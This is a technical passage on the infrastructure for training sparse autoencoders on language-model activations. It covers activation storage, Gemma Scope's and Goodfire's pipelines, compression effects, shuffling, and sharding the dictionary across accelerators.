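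Generating activations during training takes extra computation instead of storage. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so running an 8-billion-parameter model up to its middle layer takes about 8 billion operations per token. The example run's encoder takes 8.6 billion (2 × 4,096 × 1,048,576). If the rest of the SAE takes little computation, generating the activations about doubles the run's total. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the encoder takes only 0.54 billion operations, so nearly all the computation goes into the language model. Training ten such SAEs one after another, each with its own generation pass, would take about 85 billion operations per token, compared with about 13 billion if they all used one stored set of activations.

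Storage is therefore most useful for small dictionaries and for training many SAEs on one layer. Koriagin and colleagues note that SAEs of different sizes, sparsity levels and architectures can share activations from one generation pass. DeepMind also stored activations for this practical reason, since the team wanted to vary sparsity separately from the other settings and retrain SAEs at will. Lieberum and colleagues would generate activations during training if disk space were strictly limited, if the disks were too slow, or if they knew the exact settings of every SAE in advance. In that last case, all the SAEs could train together on a single pass without storing activations.

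They also estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, though they add that the numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. At retail cloud prices, the estimate can easily fail. *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, a blog post about storing GPT-2 small's activations in Amazon S3, gives a price of about $0.79 per terabyte per day. At that price, storing the example run's 66 TB would cost $52 a day. Regenerating the activations with a full pass of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A GPU that sustains 500 trillion operations per second, about half the peak of an H100, would need 71 hours. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $180, as much as three and a half days of storage. Even if the GPU ran at a fifth of that speed, storage would become more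 expensive than regeneration within three weeks.

DeepMind's estimate makes more sense for a company that owns its hard drives and pays much less per terabyte. A team that rents everything should calculate the cost with its own prices. It may still decide to store activations, since doing so saves researchers' time as well as money. Replaying a smaller set, as in the previous section, makes storage more attractive because the example run might then need only 10 to 21 TB.

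### Gemma Scope's pipeline

DeepMind's team saved the attention head outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It shuffled the activations and wrote them to hard drives as raw bytes, at 32 bits per number, in shards of 10 to 20 gibibytes. At the width of Gemma 2 9B, a shard holds roughly 0.75 to 1.5 million activations, and the activations from one site, such as the MLP output at one layer, fill between 5,000 and 11,000 shards.

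For 8 billion tokens at every site of the two models, Lieberum and colleagues give a total of about 17 pebibytes (PiB, each 1,024 TiB). This also checks out. The 9B model has 42 layers and so 126 sites at about 100 TiB, and the 2B model has 78 sites at about 67 TiB. The project's total was about 20 PiB, because some SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, others used the 27B model, and the team kept a generous reserve of extra tokens. (Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, reached about 110 petabytes.)

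Reading the data back was harder than storing it. One SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB per second to avoid waiting for data, and the team often trained several SAEs at once on the same site, with different sparsity settings. If each training job read the disks separately, the load would multiply. The team put shared servers between the disks and the jobs instead:

1. Several servers handle each site, and each one reads its own contiguous slice of the data, so the disk reads run in parallel.
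2. A server keeps a fixed number of batches in memory, and all the training jobs for that site request batches from it.
3. As requests come in, the server keeps reading new data and overwrites the oldest batches.
4. Each job records which batches it has already processed.

With this arrangement, a single read from disk can serve all jobs running at about the same speed. But wide SAEs take longer per step, some jobs crash, and the cluster sometimes interrupts a job to give its machines to another. When a job falls behind, the server overwrites batches it still needs. The job can identify the missed batches from its own record, and the servers can go through the dataset again to supply them.

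The drawback is that different SAEs don't necessarily train on the same data or in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues considered this far outweighed by the gain in efficiency. It probably makes little difference when comparing average reconstruction error after billions of tokens.

### How fast the data must arrive

The read rate is the size of a batch in bytes divided by the time per step. DeepMind's team could process one batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B is 56 mebibytes (MiB), so training this SAE requires reading about 1.2 GiB per second, which agrees with the figure of more than 1 GiB per second.

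In the example run, a batch of 32,768 activations takes up 256 MiB at 16 bits. Suppose that eight accelerators each sustain 500 trillion operations per second, and that the encoder's forward multiplication is the only slow part of the step. It takes

$$2 \times 32{,}768 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, which the eight accelerators finish in 0.07 seconds. The disks must then deliver about 3.5 GiB per second, or 7 GiB per second at 32 bits. A hard drive reads very roughly 0.2 GB per second, so around twenty of them would have to work in parallel to supply even the 16-bit data. These are upper estimates, since real steps also include communication and optimizer work. An SAE that treats all its latents as dense does about five multiplications of this size per step and needs only 0.7 GiB per second.

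The same reasoning gives a general rule. The data per token and the arithmetic per token both grow in proportion to the activation width, so the width cancels out. For 16-bit activations and an SAE whose only large cost is the encoder,

$$\text{bytes per second} = \frac{R}{n}$$

where $R$ is the combined speed of the accelerators in operations per second and $n$ is the number of latents. *Small* dictionaries are therefore the ones that strain the disks. With 65,536 latents, the same eight accelerators could use 57 GiB per second, more than most storage systems deliver, and a team would do better to use fewer accelerators per SAE or to train many SAEs from one shared read.

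The S3 project ran into this limit as its SAE got faster. An ordinary TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on a 16-gigabyte GPU used only about 50 megabytes (MB) of activations per second. Switching to a Switch SAE, a variant that sends each activation to just one of several parts of the dictionary, raised consumption to around 550 MB per second. Amazon's standard download tools could not sustain more than 250 MB per second. Sending many parallel requests directly to the storage service raised the download rate above 1,000 MB per second, and the SAE trained on 300 million stored activations in 26 minutes. That time excludes generating the activations, which is fair only if other training runs reuse them.

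### Running the language model alongside the SAE

Academic groups rarely have petabytes of fast storage. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B without saving activations in advance. Each GPU holds a copy of the language model and a buffer in memory. The language model fills the buffer with activations, the SAE trains on random samples from it, and the language model refills it once half of them have been used. The SAE doesn't train while the language model is running. According to the paper, a single A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size.

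They estimate that storing the activations would take about 2 TB of disk space and reads of at least 500 MB per second. The storage figure is low for a large run. At 8,192 bytes per activation, 2 TB holds about 244 million activations, or 3% of what the example run uses without replay. Their own method also repeats work. They trained SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents at each site, and if the two widths are trained in separate runs, the same activations have to be generated twice.

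EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, an open training library, also keeps no activations on disk. Its documentation describes the same trade-off, in which avoiding storage makes it slower to try new settings. The library recovers some of the lost efficiency by training SAEs for many layers during one pass of the language model, with the SAEs distributed across GPUs by layer. In one documented example, it trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, using at most 48 gigabytes of memory on each and running the language model in 8-bit precision to save memory. This is a strong alternative to disk for training SAEs on all layers with settings chosen beforehand, because each added layer requires more storage but barely increases the compute needed for the forward pass.

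SAELens, another widely used library, supports both methods. By default, it runs the language model during training, but a separate tool can save the activations first. The library's guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends saving them especially for experiments with training settings, but warns that they may take more disk space than the user has. The settings for training must match those for saving, because the saved activations depend on the model, the layer and the length of the text passages.

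Whether generating activations slows training depends on how efficiently the language model runs. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found a standard implementation of Gemma 1 2B very slow on their four TPU chips. They rewrote the model with compressed weights and kept its activations in a buffer spread over the chips. SAE training then became the bottleneck, at about 4,400 tokens per second. Training SAEs at several sparsity levels on one stream of activations would therefore have gained them little, and they did not try it.

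### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

The largest open models need several GPUs just to run, and simple research code runs them very slowly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected 3 billion activations in a single night from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model (*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, 2026). At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive rate, this would have taken nearly a year.

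Goodfire used an inference server, a program that answers many users' requests at once while keeping the GPUs busy. It chose SGLang over vLLM, the other leading open server, because it expected SGLang to need fewer code changes. The techniques that make inference servers fast also make it hard to tell which activation belongs to which token. The servers join tokens from unrelated requests into one long sequence, process long documents in chunks over separate passes, and split the model across several GPUs.

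Two decisions kept the changes small. First, Goodfire processed only existing text. A language model can read a whole passage in parallel but has to write one token at a time, which is far slower per token. If the SAE is to train on the model's own writing, the model can generate that text beforehand and read it back in a second pass. Processing only existing text also let Goodfire ignore CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that mainly speed up writing and make it hard to insert extra steps. Second, Goodfire copied the residual stream right after the model adds the MLP's output. By then the eight GPUs have combined their partial results, so Goodfire didn't need to piece activations together.

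The remaining problem was to get the data off the GPU without making the model wait. Goodfire's version does this in stages:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and the model carries on.
2. The program adds a short record to a queue, with the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal for when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread waits for the signal and moves the activations into a reserved area of ordinary memory that the GPU can write to directly.
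4. Another thread splits the mixed batch back into documents, labels each activation with its position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in six hours. Goodfire estimated that a simpler approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware. Kimi K2's activations are 7,168 numbers wide and would fill 43 TB at 16 bits, but compression reduced the files to about 33 TB.

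A model this large favors storing activations. At the speed assumed above, eight accelerators could train an SAE with a million latents on about 266,000 of these activations per second, and generating them that quickly would take 19 of Goodfire's eight-GPU machines. The harvest used about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,200 at $2.50 an hour, which would pay for about 46 days of storage at the S3 price, compared with three and a half days for the 8-billion-parameter model. The compute for a forward pass grows with the number of parameters in use, while storage grows only with the width.

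Teams may no longer need to modify a server to save activations. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes a feature, built into vLLM since version 0.18.0, that saves them while the model runs. It is mainly meant for training small draft models, which speed up a large model by guessing its next tokens, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* also lists offline analysis of a model's internals as a use. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool, the feature writes the activations of selected layers to files along with their token IDs. IBM's *vLLM Hook* is a plugin that can save to disk or shared memory, and can do so without holding up the model. Another plugin, *vLLM-Lens*, can read the residual stream of models as large as Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Before collecting activations for billions of tokens, a team should test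 whether any of these tools can write files as fast as the model runs.

### What compression does to the latents

Storing each number in fewer bits saves space but changes the data the SAE learns from. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured the effect by training SAEs on compressed copies of the same activations. The main tests used layer 6 of GPT-2 small and a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, trained for slightly more than 1.5 passes over 20 million stored activations. The reference SAE trained on the 32-bit originals, and each SAE trained on a compressed copy started from the same random weights and saw the same tokens in the same order. For comparison, Yeung also trained SAEs on the originals with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the token order. Yeung then counted how many of the reference SAE's latents had a match in each new SAE.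 A match was a latent whose activity on held-out text had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference latent's activity.

| Stored format | Bytes per activation | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (identical data) | 3,072 | 100% |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 59.3% |
| 16-bit (bf16) | 1,536 | 55.6% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 772 | 52.7% |
| 8-bit, simple | 772 | 46.6% |
| 4-bit, standardized | 388 | 38.0% |
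| 4-bit, simple | 388 | 16.0% |
| 32-bit, different random seed | 3,072 | 23.0% |

The drop from 100% to 59% for ordinary 16-bit storage mostly reflects how unstable SAE training is. When Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow, only 70.5% of the latents still had a match. In one run, a tiny change to the first batch reduced matches about as much as the same change to every batch, while the same change at step 4,000 of 8,000 had almost no effect. DeepMind's training jobs, which could receive different data in different orders, might therefore have learned partly different latents even with identical settings.

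Training with a different random seed is a better comparison. Most researchers accept that change as harmless, and it leaves only 23.0% of latents with a match. Every format in the table except simple 4-bit storage changes the latents less than a different seed does. Simple storage uses one scale for all the numbers in an activation. A few coordinates of the residual stream are much larger than the others, so with only 16 levels, most of the ordinary values are rounded to nearly zero. Simple 4-bit storage did more damage on Pythia-1.4B, where 2.8% and 0.8% of latents matched at two layers, compared with 15.7% and 18.4% for a different seed.

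Standardizing each coordinate first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, helps. It takes no extra space per activation and raised the share of matched latents on GPT-2 from 16% to 38%. Also mixing the coordinates with a fixed random rotation made no detectable difference at 4 bits. Keeping only the 256 most important directions in the data, a common way to shrink vectors, was far worse than either, with only 7.8% of latents matched.

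Reconstruction error would not have revealed most of these differences. The fraction of variance left unexplained stayed between 0.1355 and 0.1361 for every format that preserved more latents than a change of seed did, even as the share of matched latents fell from about 60% to 38%. Unexplained variance rose to 0.197 with simple 4-bit storage and to 0.364 when only the 256 most important directions were kept. With ten times more training, SAEs from different seeds agreed on 42.3% of latents and standardized, rotated 4-bit storage preserved 46.3%, so the effect of good compression had become hard to distinguish from that of changing the seed. Simple 4-bit storage still preserved only about 16%.

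Storing activations in bf16, a 16-bit format, loses nothing for the many teams that already run the language model in bf16, so 4-bit storage realistically saves them a factor of four. Yeung tested whether to use that saving to store activations from more text. An SAE trained on 79 million 4-bit activations agreed with reference SAEs from other seeds exactly as well as one trained on 20 million 16-bit activations, which take up the same storage space. This fits the replay results in the previous section, where reconstruction levelled off at about 1,220 distinct activations per latent. Yeung's smaller set already had about 1,600 per latent, so more text could add little. A dictionary with too few stored activations per latent might benefit more.

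Compression hardly speeds up training either. On an A100, the fastest 4-bit set-up was only 9% faster than the fastest 32-bit one, because the disk was not the bottleneck. Unpacking 4-bit data on the CPU made training slower than with 32-bit data, so it should happen on the GPU. Smaller files helped when storage was slow. One 32-bit run needed about 367 MB per second but received only 269, and it trained at 41% of full speed.

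In the example run, standardized 4-bit storage would reduce 66 TB to about 16 TB, or to between 3 and 5 TB when combined with replay. However, Yeung's percentages cover only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of the dictionary in these tests, so they are weak evidence about the rarer latents that justify such a large dictionary. With 64 of 1,048,576 latents active at a time, the average latent in the example run fires on 0.006% of tokens. Nobody has measured how 4-bit storage affects latents that rare, so a team looking for them has reason to keep 16 bits and save space in some other way.

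## Shuffling activations across contexts

A language model reads text in contexts, passages that can run to thousands of tokens, and activations from the same context tend to resemble one another. Nearly every activation from an article on cancer treatment, for example, carries some information about medicine and formal English. If an SAE received activations in the order the language model computes them, a batch of 32,768 would come from 16 contexts of 2,048 tokens. Teams therefore usually mix activations from many contexts before forming batches. A rough mix takes a few gigabytes of memory, while a complete one requires storing all the activations on disk.

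### What a correlated batch is worth

Each training step averages the gradients of all the tokens in a batch, and an average over more independent tokens is less noisy. Suppose that the gradients of two tokens have correlation $\rho$ if they share a context and zero otherwise. A batch of $B$ tokens, with $m$ from each context, is then only as informative as

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \frac{B}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

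independent tokens. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people per household. Take $\rho = 0.05$, a value chosen purely for illustration. The batch from 16 contexts is then worth 317 independent tokens, although the accelerators do the arithmetic for all 32,768. Even at $\rho = 0.01$ it is worth only about 1,500. Longer contexts soon stop helping, because at $\rho = 0.05$ no context can be worth more than $1/\rho = 20$ independent tokens.

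A single $\rho$ obscures large differences between latents. A latent for commas fires at a similar rate in most documents, while one for an obscure chemical fires in rare bursts. Suppose the chemical's name appears once per million tokens on average. If the mentions fall at random, the chance that 10 million tokens contain none is about 1 in 22,000. If each document that mentions the chemical does so thirty times, such documents appear only once per 30 million tokens on average, and 72% of 10-million-token stretches contain no mention. By the usual definition, the chemical's latent would then count as dead most of the time, even if it worked perfectly.

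### Mixing in memory

The method with the least overhead is to shuffle the documents and leave each one's tokens together. It needs no extra memory or disk traffic, and it prevents long runs of one kind of text, such as a million tokens of Python. For stored activations, the equivalent is to read the files in random order, which is the first option in *Shuffling data*, a guide to the data-processing library Ray. Neither method reduces the correlation between activations from the same context.

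A buffer in memory like Llama Scope's shuffles activations much better. The language model refills it when half the activations are gone, and the program mixes old and new activations at each refill. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used a buffer of roughly 500,000 activations this way, with batches of 4,096, but read the activations from disk. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a buffer of a million tokens as giving a "reasonably uniform shuffle" without storing the whole dataset.

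At the example run's 8,192 bytes per activation, a buffer of a million activations takes up 8.2 GB. Training SAEs on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B at once would require 36 such buffers, or 295 GB.

A buffer of a million activations can be large enough for small batches but too small for large ones. It holds only 488 contexts of 2,048 tokens. If they are well mixed, each token in a batch of 4,096 has about eight others from its own context, and each token in a batch of 32,768 has about 67. Refilling the buffer when it is half empty reduces the 67 to about 45, because leftover activations from older contexts mix with the new ones. To reduce that number to one, the example run would need a buffer of about 45 million activations, or 366 GB, which a large server can hold.

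### Mixing on disk

Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind shuffled activations in fixed buckets of about a million. They collected each bucket in memory, shuffled it and wrote it to disk. Jane Street's *how to shuffle a big dataset* describes the standard method for shuffling data that fits in memory, which swaps each item with a randomly drawn one. Bucket shuffling adds no disk traffic, because a team that stores activations has to write and read them once anyway.

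However, each context stays in its bucket. With batches of 32,768 tokens, one bucket supplies about 30 consecutive batches from the same 488 contexts, so all thirty mentions of the obscure chemical fall within a million tokens.

Reading from many buckets at once fixes most of this with little loss of read speed. The example run could keep 64 buckets open and take 512 activations from each per batch. Each piece is 4 MiB, which a disk can read fairly efficiently, and a token then shares its batch with only about one other from its context. The 64 buckets should come from random places in the dataset, because parallel reading blurs the boundaries between files but leaves the large-scale order visible, as *How to shuffle in TensorFlow* illustrates with colour-coded data.

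A complete shuffle might seem to require reading single activations from random places on the disk. A hard drive manages perhaps 150 such reads per second, or about 1 MB per second, compared with roughly 200 MB per second for continuous reading. Flash drives cope far better, but 66 TB of flash is expensive. The two-pass shuffle avoids random reads altogether. Code by the GitHub user Nipsuli sets it out:

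1. In the first pass, the program goes through the data in order and appends each row to one of $M$ piles, chosen at random.
2. In the second pass, it loads one pile at a time into memory and shuffles it.

After both passes, any row can end up in any position. The second pass can run on each pile when it is loaded for training, which avoids writing the shuffled data back to disk.

The table compares the methods for the example run, assuming contexts of 2,048 tokens and $\rho = 0.05$. The fourth column gives the average number of other tokens in the batch that share a given token's context.

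| Method | Memory | Extra disk traffic | Others from the same context | Effective batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled documents only | one batch (0.3 GB) | none | 2,047 | 317 |
| Buffer of 1 million, refilled at half | 8.2 GB | none | 45 | 10,100 |
| Buckets of 1 million, read singly | 8.2 GB | none | 67 | 7,500 |
| Buckets of 1 million, 64 at a time | 8.2 GB | none | 1 | 31,100 |
| Two-pass shuffle | about 16 GB | none to 131 TB | 0.01 | 32,800 |

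The effective sizes include only the effect of overlap within a batch. When successive batches also share contexts, as they do with a small buffer or a single bucket, some of the same noise recurs at the next step, so these two methods are probably somewhat worse than their effective sizes suggest.

### A full shuffle of the example run

The example run's 8 billion activations take up 66 TB. With 4,096 piles, each holds about 1.95 million activations, or 16 GB, which fits easily in a server's memory. Pile sizes vary by only about 0.1%, so a little spare memory is enough.

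The first pass also needs memory, because appending activations to the piles one by one would take billions of tiny writes. The program should instead collect a block of activations for each pile and write the block at once. Blocks of 4 MiB for 4,096 piles take up 17 GB. A dataset of size $S$ and a memory of size $R$ require $S/R$ piles, which leaves $R^2/S$ of memory for each block. With 16 GB of memory, each block is about 4 MB. With 1 GB, it is only 15 kB, which holds fewer than two activations and is too small to write efficiently. *How to shuffle in TensorFlow* handles such cases by splitting the piles again, in a number of stages that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

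The extra traffic depends on when the team decides to shuffle. If the program writes each activation to a randomly chosen pile as the language model produces it, and shuffles each pile as training reads it, the full shuffle adds no traffic beyond that of ordinary storage. If the activations are already on disk in document order, the first pass has to read and rewrite all 66 TB. At 3.5 GiB per second, the upper estimate of the run's read rate in the previous section, reading and rewriting each take about five hours.

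Replay makes the first pass smaller, but Koriagin and colleagues warn that activations from one context are correlated, so their sampling argument for how many distinct activations an SAE needs is not guaranteed to hold. Shuffling can't fix this because it adds no new contexts. The 1.3 billion activations suggested earlier for the example run would come from only about 630,000 contexts if the team kept every token.

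A better way to fill the same space is to run the language model over all 8 billion tokens and keep a random sixth of the activations, which then come from nearly 4 million contexts. At the rental price used in the previous section, this raises the cost of generating the activations from about $30 to $180.

### What the large projects did

Anthropic states in its April 2024 recipe, and repeats in its January 2025 recipe, that the rows of the dataset "are shuffled". Between the two, its batch size rose from 2,048 or 4,096 to 32,768. This increase doesn't worsen the mixing if the shuffle is complete, but with a fixed buffer it would put at least eight times as many tokens from each context into a batch.

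Lieberum and colleagues speculate that a perfect shuffle would not have improved DeepMind's SAEs significantly, but they did not check this systematically. The guess seems reasonable for their batches of 4,096. If their training contexts were 1,024 tokens long, as in their evaluation, a token shared its batch with about four others from its context. At $\rho = 0.05$, a perfect shuffle would then have raised the effective batch size by about a fifth. With batches of 32,768, the same buckets would give an effective size of only about 12,000, so the guess is not a reliable guide for teams using larger batches.

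OpenAI used contexts of 64 tokens in all its experiments. Its usual batch of 131,072 tokens therefore held activations from at least 2,048 contexts, and from more if the team shuffled. With contexts of 2,048 tokens and no shuffling, the same batch would have covered only 64 contexts. At $\rho = 0.05$, the shorter contexts raise the effective batch size from about 1,300 to about 32,000, though the real gain is probably smaller because neighbouring tokens are likely to be more alike than distant ones.

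This benefit is an inference from the numbers and may not have influenced OpenAI's choice. Gao and colleagues say they used a large batch to allow more parallelism. They list the short context as a limitation, because 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. A latent that tracks the plot of a story or a variable defined a page earlier is unlikely to form on contexts this short. Shuffling activations from longer contexts gives well-mixed batches without this limitation.

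### Whether shuffling improves the result

An early informal experiment on a one-layer transformer found no benefit from shuffling. The SAEs were normally trained on batches of 4,096 activations drawn from a shuffled buffer of 524,288. Three SAEs trained without shuffling, on documents in random order, did at least as well as the best SAEs trained with it on the trade-off between L0 and the language model's loss. The experimenter had expected much worse results and still did not recommend giving up shuffling.

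However, the set-up favoured unshuffled training. The contexts were only 128 tokens long, so even an unshuffled batch held 32 of them, and a one-layer model has little opportunity to spread information about the context across its tokens.

Leo Gao, first author on the OpenAI study, has argued that this is the wrong comparison. He thinks an unshuffled run with a well-tuned learning rate and batch size eventually reaches the same result, so the comparison should measure how much compute it wastes on the way. For example, a batch containing 64 copies of the same data would be only as useful as a batch a 64th of the size, but would use 64 times as much compute. Gao guessed from preliminary experiments and intuition that the waste is substantial.

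A sceptic replied that OpenAI's batches were so large that 2,048 blocks of 64 consecutive tokens should train an SAE about as efficiently as 131,072 scattered tokens. Gao gave an 80% probability that the blocks would be substantially less efficient. He pointed out that OpenAI's training curves, plotted against the number of tokens, looked roughly the same for batches of 4,096 and 131,072. This suggests that even the larger batch was below the critical batch size, the point beyond which a larger batch saves few training steps. Correlation between tokens does the most damage below that point, where losing independent tokens slows training in proportion, whereas well above it the extra tokens contribute little even when they are independent.

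The OpenAI paper only partly supports Gao. It found that batch size had little effect on the loss at convergence but substantially affected the best loss for a given amount of compute. In a run that stops well before convergence, some of a 131,072-token batch may already be redundant, in which case correlation would do less harm than Gao expected.

The sceptic then suggested why Gao might be right about large models. If a model uses only the current and previous token, its activations contain no other information from the context, while a more capable model probably keeps more information about the whole passage in every activation. Activations within a context would then be more correlated in larger models, and not shuffling would be more wasteful. This would also explain why the one-layer experiment found no harm. It is easy to check by comparing the cosine similarity of activations within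 and across contexts in models of several sizes.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) came closer to a controlled test of shuffling. The loss in end-to-end training depends partly on how the SAE's output changes the language model's predictions. Computing it requires whole passages in their original order, so the activations can't be shuffled. Karvonen took TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, already trained on shuffled activations, and fine-tuned them for 25 million tokens with either 2 or 32 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch. The SAEBench scores differed only slightly. This suggests that using few passages per batch does little harm in short fine-tuning runs, but the latents had already formed on shuffled data, and the comparison changed the batch size along with the number of passages.

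Karvonen trained SAEs end to end from the start, with one passage per batch, and they did worse on several SAEBench measures than SAEs trained on reconstruction alone. Karvonen suspects that correlated batches caused the gap. But the reconstruction-only SAEs were trained on the same passages in the same order, so the lack of shuffling can't explain the gap by itself.

Karvonen also cites the Gemma Scope paper as showing that shuffling improves performance, but the paper's description of its data includes no comparison with unshuffled activations. The case for shuffling in large runs therefore rests mainly on the argument about effective batch size. That argument is enough to justify a good shuffle because it adds so little overhead.

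### Signs of a poor shuffle

Poor mixing makes the training loss jump from batch to batch as the subject matter changes, while the loss on a fixed, varied test set stays much steadier. A team can measure the effect from its logs by taking the variance of the batch losses over a short stretch of training, multiplying it by the batch size, and dividing by the variance of the single-token losses. The result should be close to 1 if the tokens are independent, and would be about 100 for a batch from 16 contexts with $\rho = 0.05$. This is only a rough guide to the effective batch size, because the losses may be more or less correlated than the gradients.

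Without shuffling, L0 also varies with the subject of the batch in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Karvonen saw L0 drift in some ReLU fine-tuning runs, possibly because the activations weren't shuffled, and corrected it by adjusting the sparsity penalty at every step. TopK holds L0 constant, so this drift doesn't appear even when the batches are poorly mixed. In BatchTopK, the cutoff for keeping a latent depends on all the tokens in the batch, so it would shift from one subject to the next.

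Other signs of poor shuffling are latents that repeatedly die and revive, and bumps in the loss that recur once per bucket or at the same place in every replay pass. To measure how much compute poor shuffling wastes, a team can train two small SAEs on the same stored activations, one in document order and one after a full shuffle, and compare how many tokens each needs to reach a given test loss. Each SAE needs its own learning rate, because the best rate for well-mixed batches may be too high for correlated ones.

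## Fitting and splitting the dictionary across accelerators

Training the example run takes much more memory than storing the finished SAE. For each of the 8.6 billion parameters, training keeps the parameter itself, its gradient and Adam's two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. At 32 bits per number, each of these four sets takes up 32 GiB, so together they fill 128 GiB. An 80-gigabyte H100 has about 79 GiB of usable memory, so the run needs at least two of them, even before the batch and the pre-activations take their share. (The earlier figure of 86 gigabytes assumed 16-bit parameters and left out the gradients.)

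OpenAI's recipe adds a fifth set, a moving average of the weights. It let training tolerate slightly higher learning rates, and Gao and colleagues used it in every experiment because of its low overhead. It takes little arithmetic, but in the example run it would fill another 32 GiB. DeepMind's recipe could run with one set fewer. Lieberum and colleagues set the decay rate of Adam's first average to zero, though they don't give memory as a reason. That average then equals the current gradient, so an optimizer doesn't need to store it separately.

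| What training stores | Bytes per parameter | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at 32 bits | 16 | 128 GiB |
| The same, plus a moving average of the weights | 20 | 160 GiB |
| 16-bit parameters and gradients, 32-bit Adam averages | 12 | 96 GiB |
| Everything at 16 bits | 8 | 64 GiB |
| 16-bit parameters and gradients, 8-bit Adam averages | 6 | 48 GiB |

A team can spread these numbers over several accelerators, store them in fewer bits, or do both.

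### One training step on a split dictionary

Tensor sharding across eight accelerators puts 131,072 of the example run's latents on each one. Everything stored for those latents takes 16 GiB, compared with 128 GiB for the full dictionary. All eight accelerators process the same batch of 32,768 activations. After they choose the active latents, an all-reduce sums their partial reconstructions to give $\hat{x}$, and each accelerator then updates its own latents.

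This update needs almost no communication. Write $e = \hat{x} - x$ for the error on one token, and $w_i$ and $d_i$ for the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $i$. If the latent is active on that token, the gradients of the reconstruction loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = 2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = 2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

Both depend only on the input, the error and the latent's own numbers, all of which the accelerator already has. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ needs a sum over all accelerators, but it is a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

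This way of splitting two consecutive matrices comes from Megatron-LM, a system for training large transformers. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, a transformer layer split this way needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. The backward all-reduce sums the gradients that the layer passes to earlier layers. SAE training can skip it because the language model supplying its input stays fixed.

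### How much data crosses the network

The all-reduce of the partial reconstructions combines 32,768 × 4,096 numbers, or 256 MiB at 16 bits each. Under pure data parallelism, the accelerators would instead combine all 8.6 billion gradient values, or 32 GiB at 32 bits each, which is 128 times as much data.

In a standard all-reduce among eight accelerators, each one sends about 1.75 times the size of the data. Over links that carry 50 GB per second, a common speed between servers, the all-reduce takes about 9 milliseconds for the reconstructions and 1.2 seconds for the gradients. The encoder's forward multiplication takes 70 milliseconds on the same eight accelerators, at the speed assumed earlier. Links inside a single server can be nine times faster, but the all-reduce for the gradients would still take about twice as long as that multiplication.

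Most of this gradient traffic would also be zeros. Under data parallelism, each of the eight accelerators processes 4,096 tokens with 64 active latents each. Without an extra loss for dead latents, at most 262,144 latents, a quarter of the dictionary, have a non-zero gradient on any one accelerator, but an ordinary all-reduce also sends the zeros for the rest.

Data parallelism combines $2n$ gradient vectors per step, while tensor sharding combines one partial reconstruction for each of the $B$ tokens in the batch. All of these vectors have the activation width, so the width cancels out of the comparison. At equal precision, tensor sharding sends less data whenever $B$ is smaller than $2n$, as it is in every large run described so far.

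On bigger clusters, a team can also train several copies of the dictionary and split each copy. The table gives the options for the example run on 64 accelerators. The last two columns show how much data each accelerator contributes to the all-reduces in one step.

| Copies | Slices per copy | Memory for parameters, gradients and Adam | Reconstructions | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 128 GiB | none | 32 GiB |
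| 8 | 8 | 16 GiB | 32 MiB | 4 GiB |
| 2 | 32 | 4 GiB | 128 MiB | 1 GiB |
| 1 | 64 | 2 GiB | 256 MiB | none |

A single copy in 64 slices needs the least memory and the least traffic. But thinner slices leave each accelerator with less arithmetic, while the partial reconstruction it sends stays the same size. If the encoder's forward multiplication is the only large computation, each of $p$ accelerators does $2dn/p$ operations per token and sends about $4d$ bytes. The arithmetic takes longer than the network as long as

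$$\frac{n}{p} > \frac{2r}{w}$$

where $r$ is one accelerator's speed in operations per second and $w$ is the number of bytes it can send per second. At 500 trillion operations and 50 GB per second, the limit is 20,000 latents per accelerator. The example run reaches it at about 52 slices, so 64 would be slightly too many unless the network were faster.

### Finding the k largest latents

TopK adds a second exchange to decide which latents to keep. To select a token's 64 largest pre-activations exactly, each accelerator finds the 64 largest among its own latents, and an all-gather sends all the candidates to every accelerator. Each accelerator then finds the 64th largest candidate and keeps its own latents whose pre-activations are at least that large.

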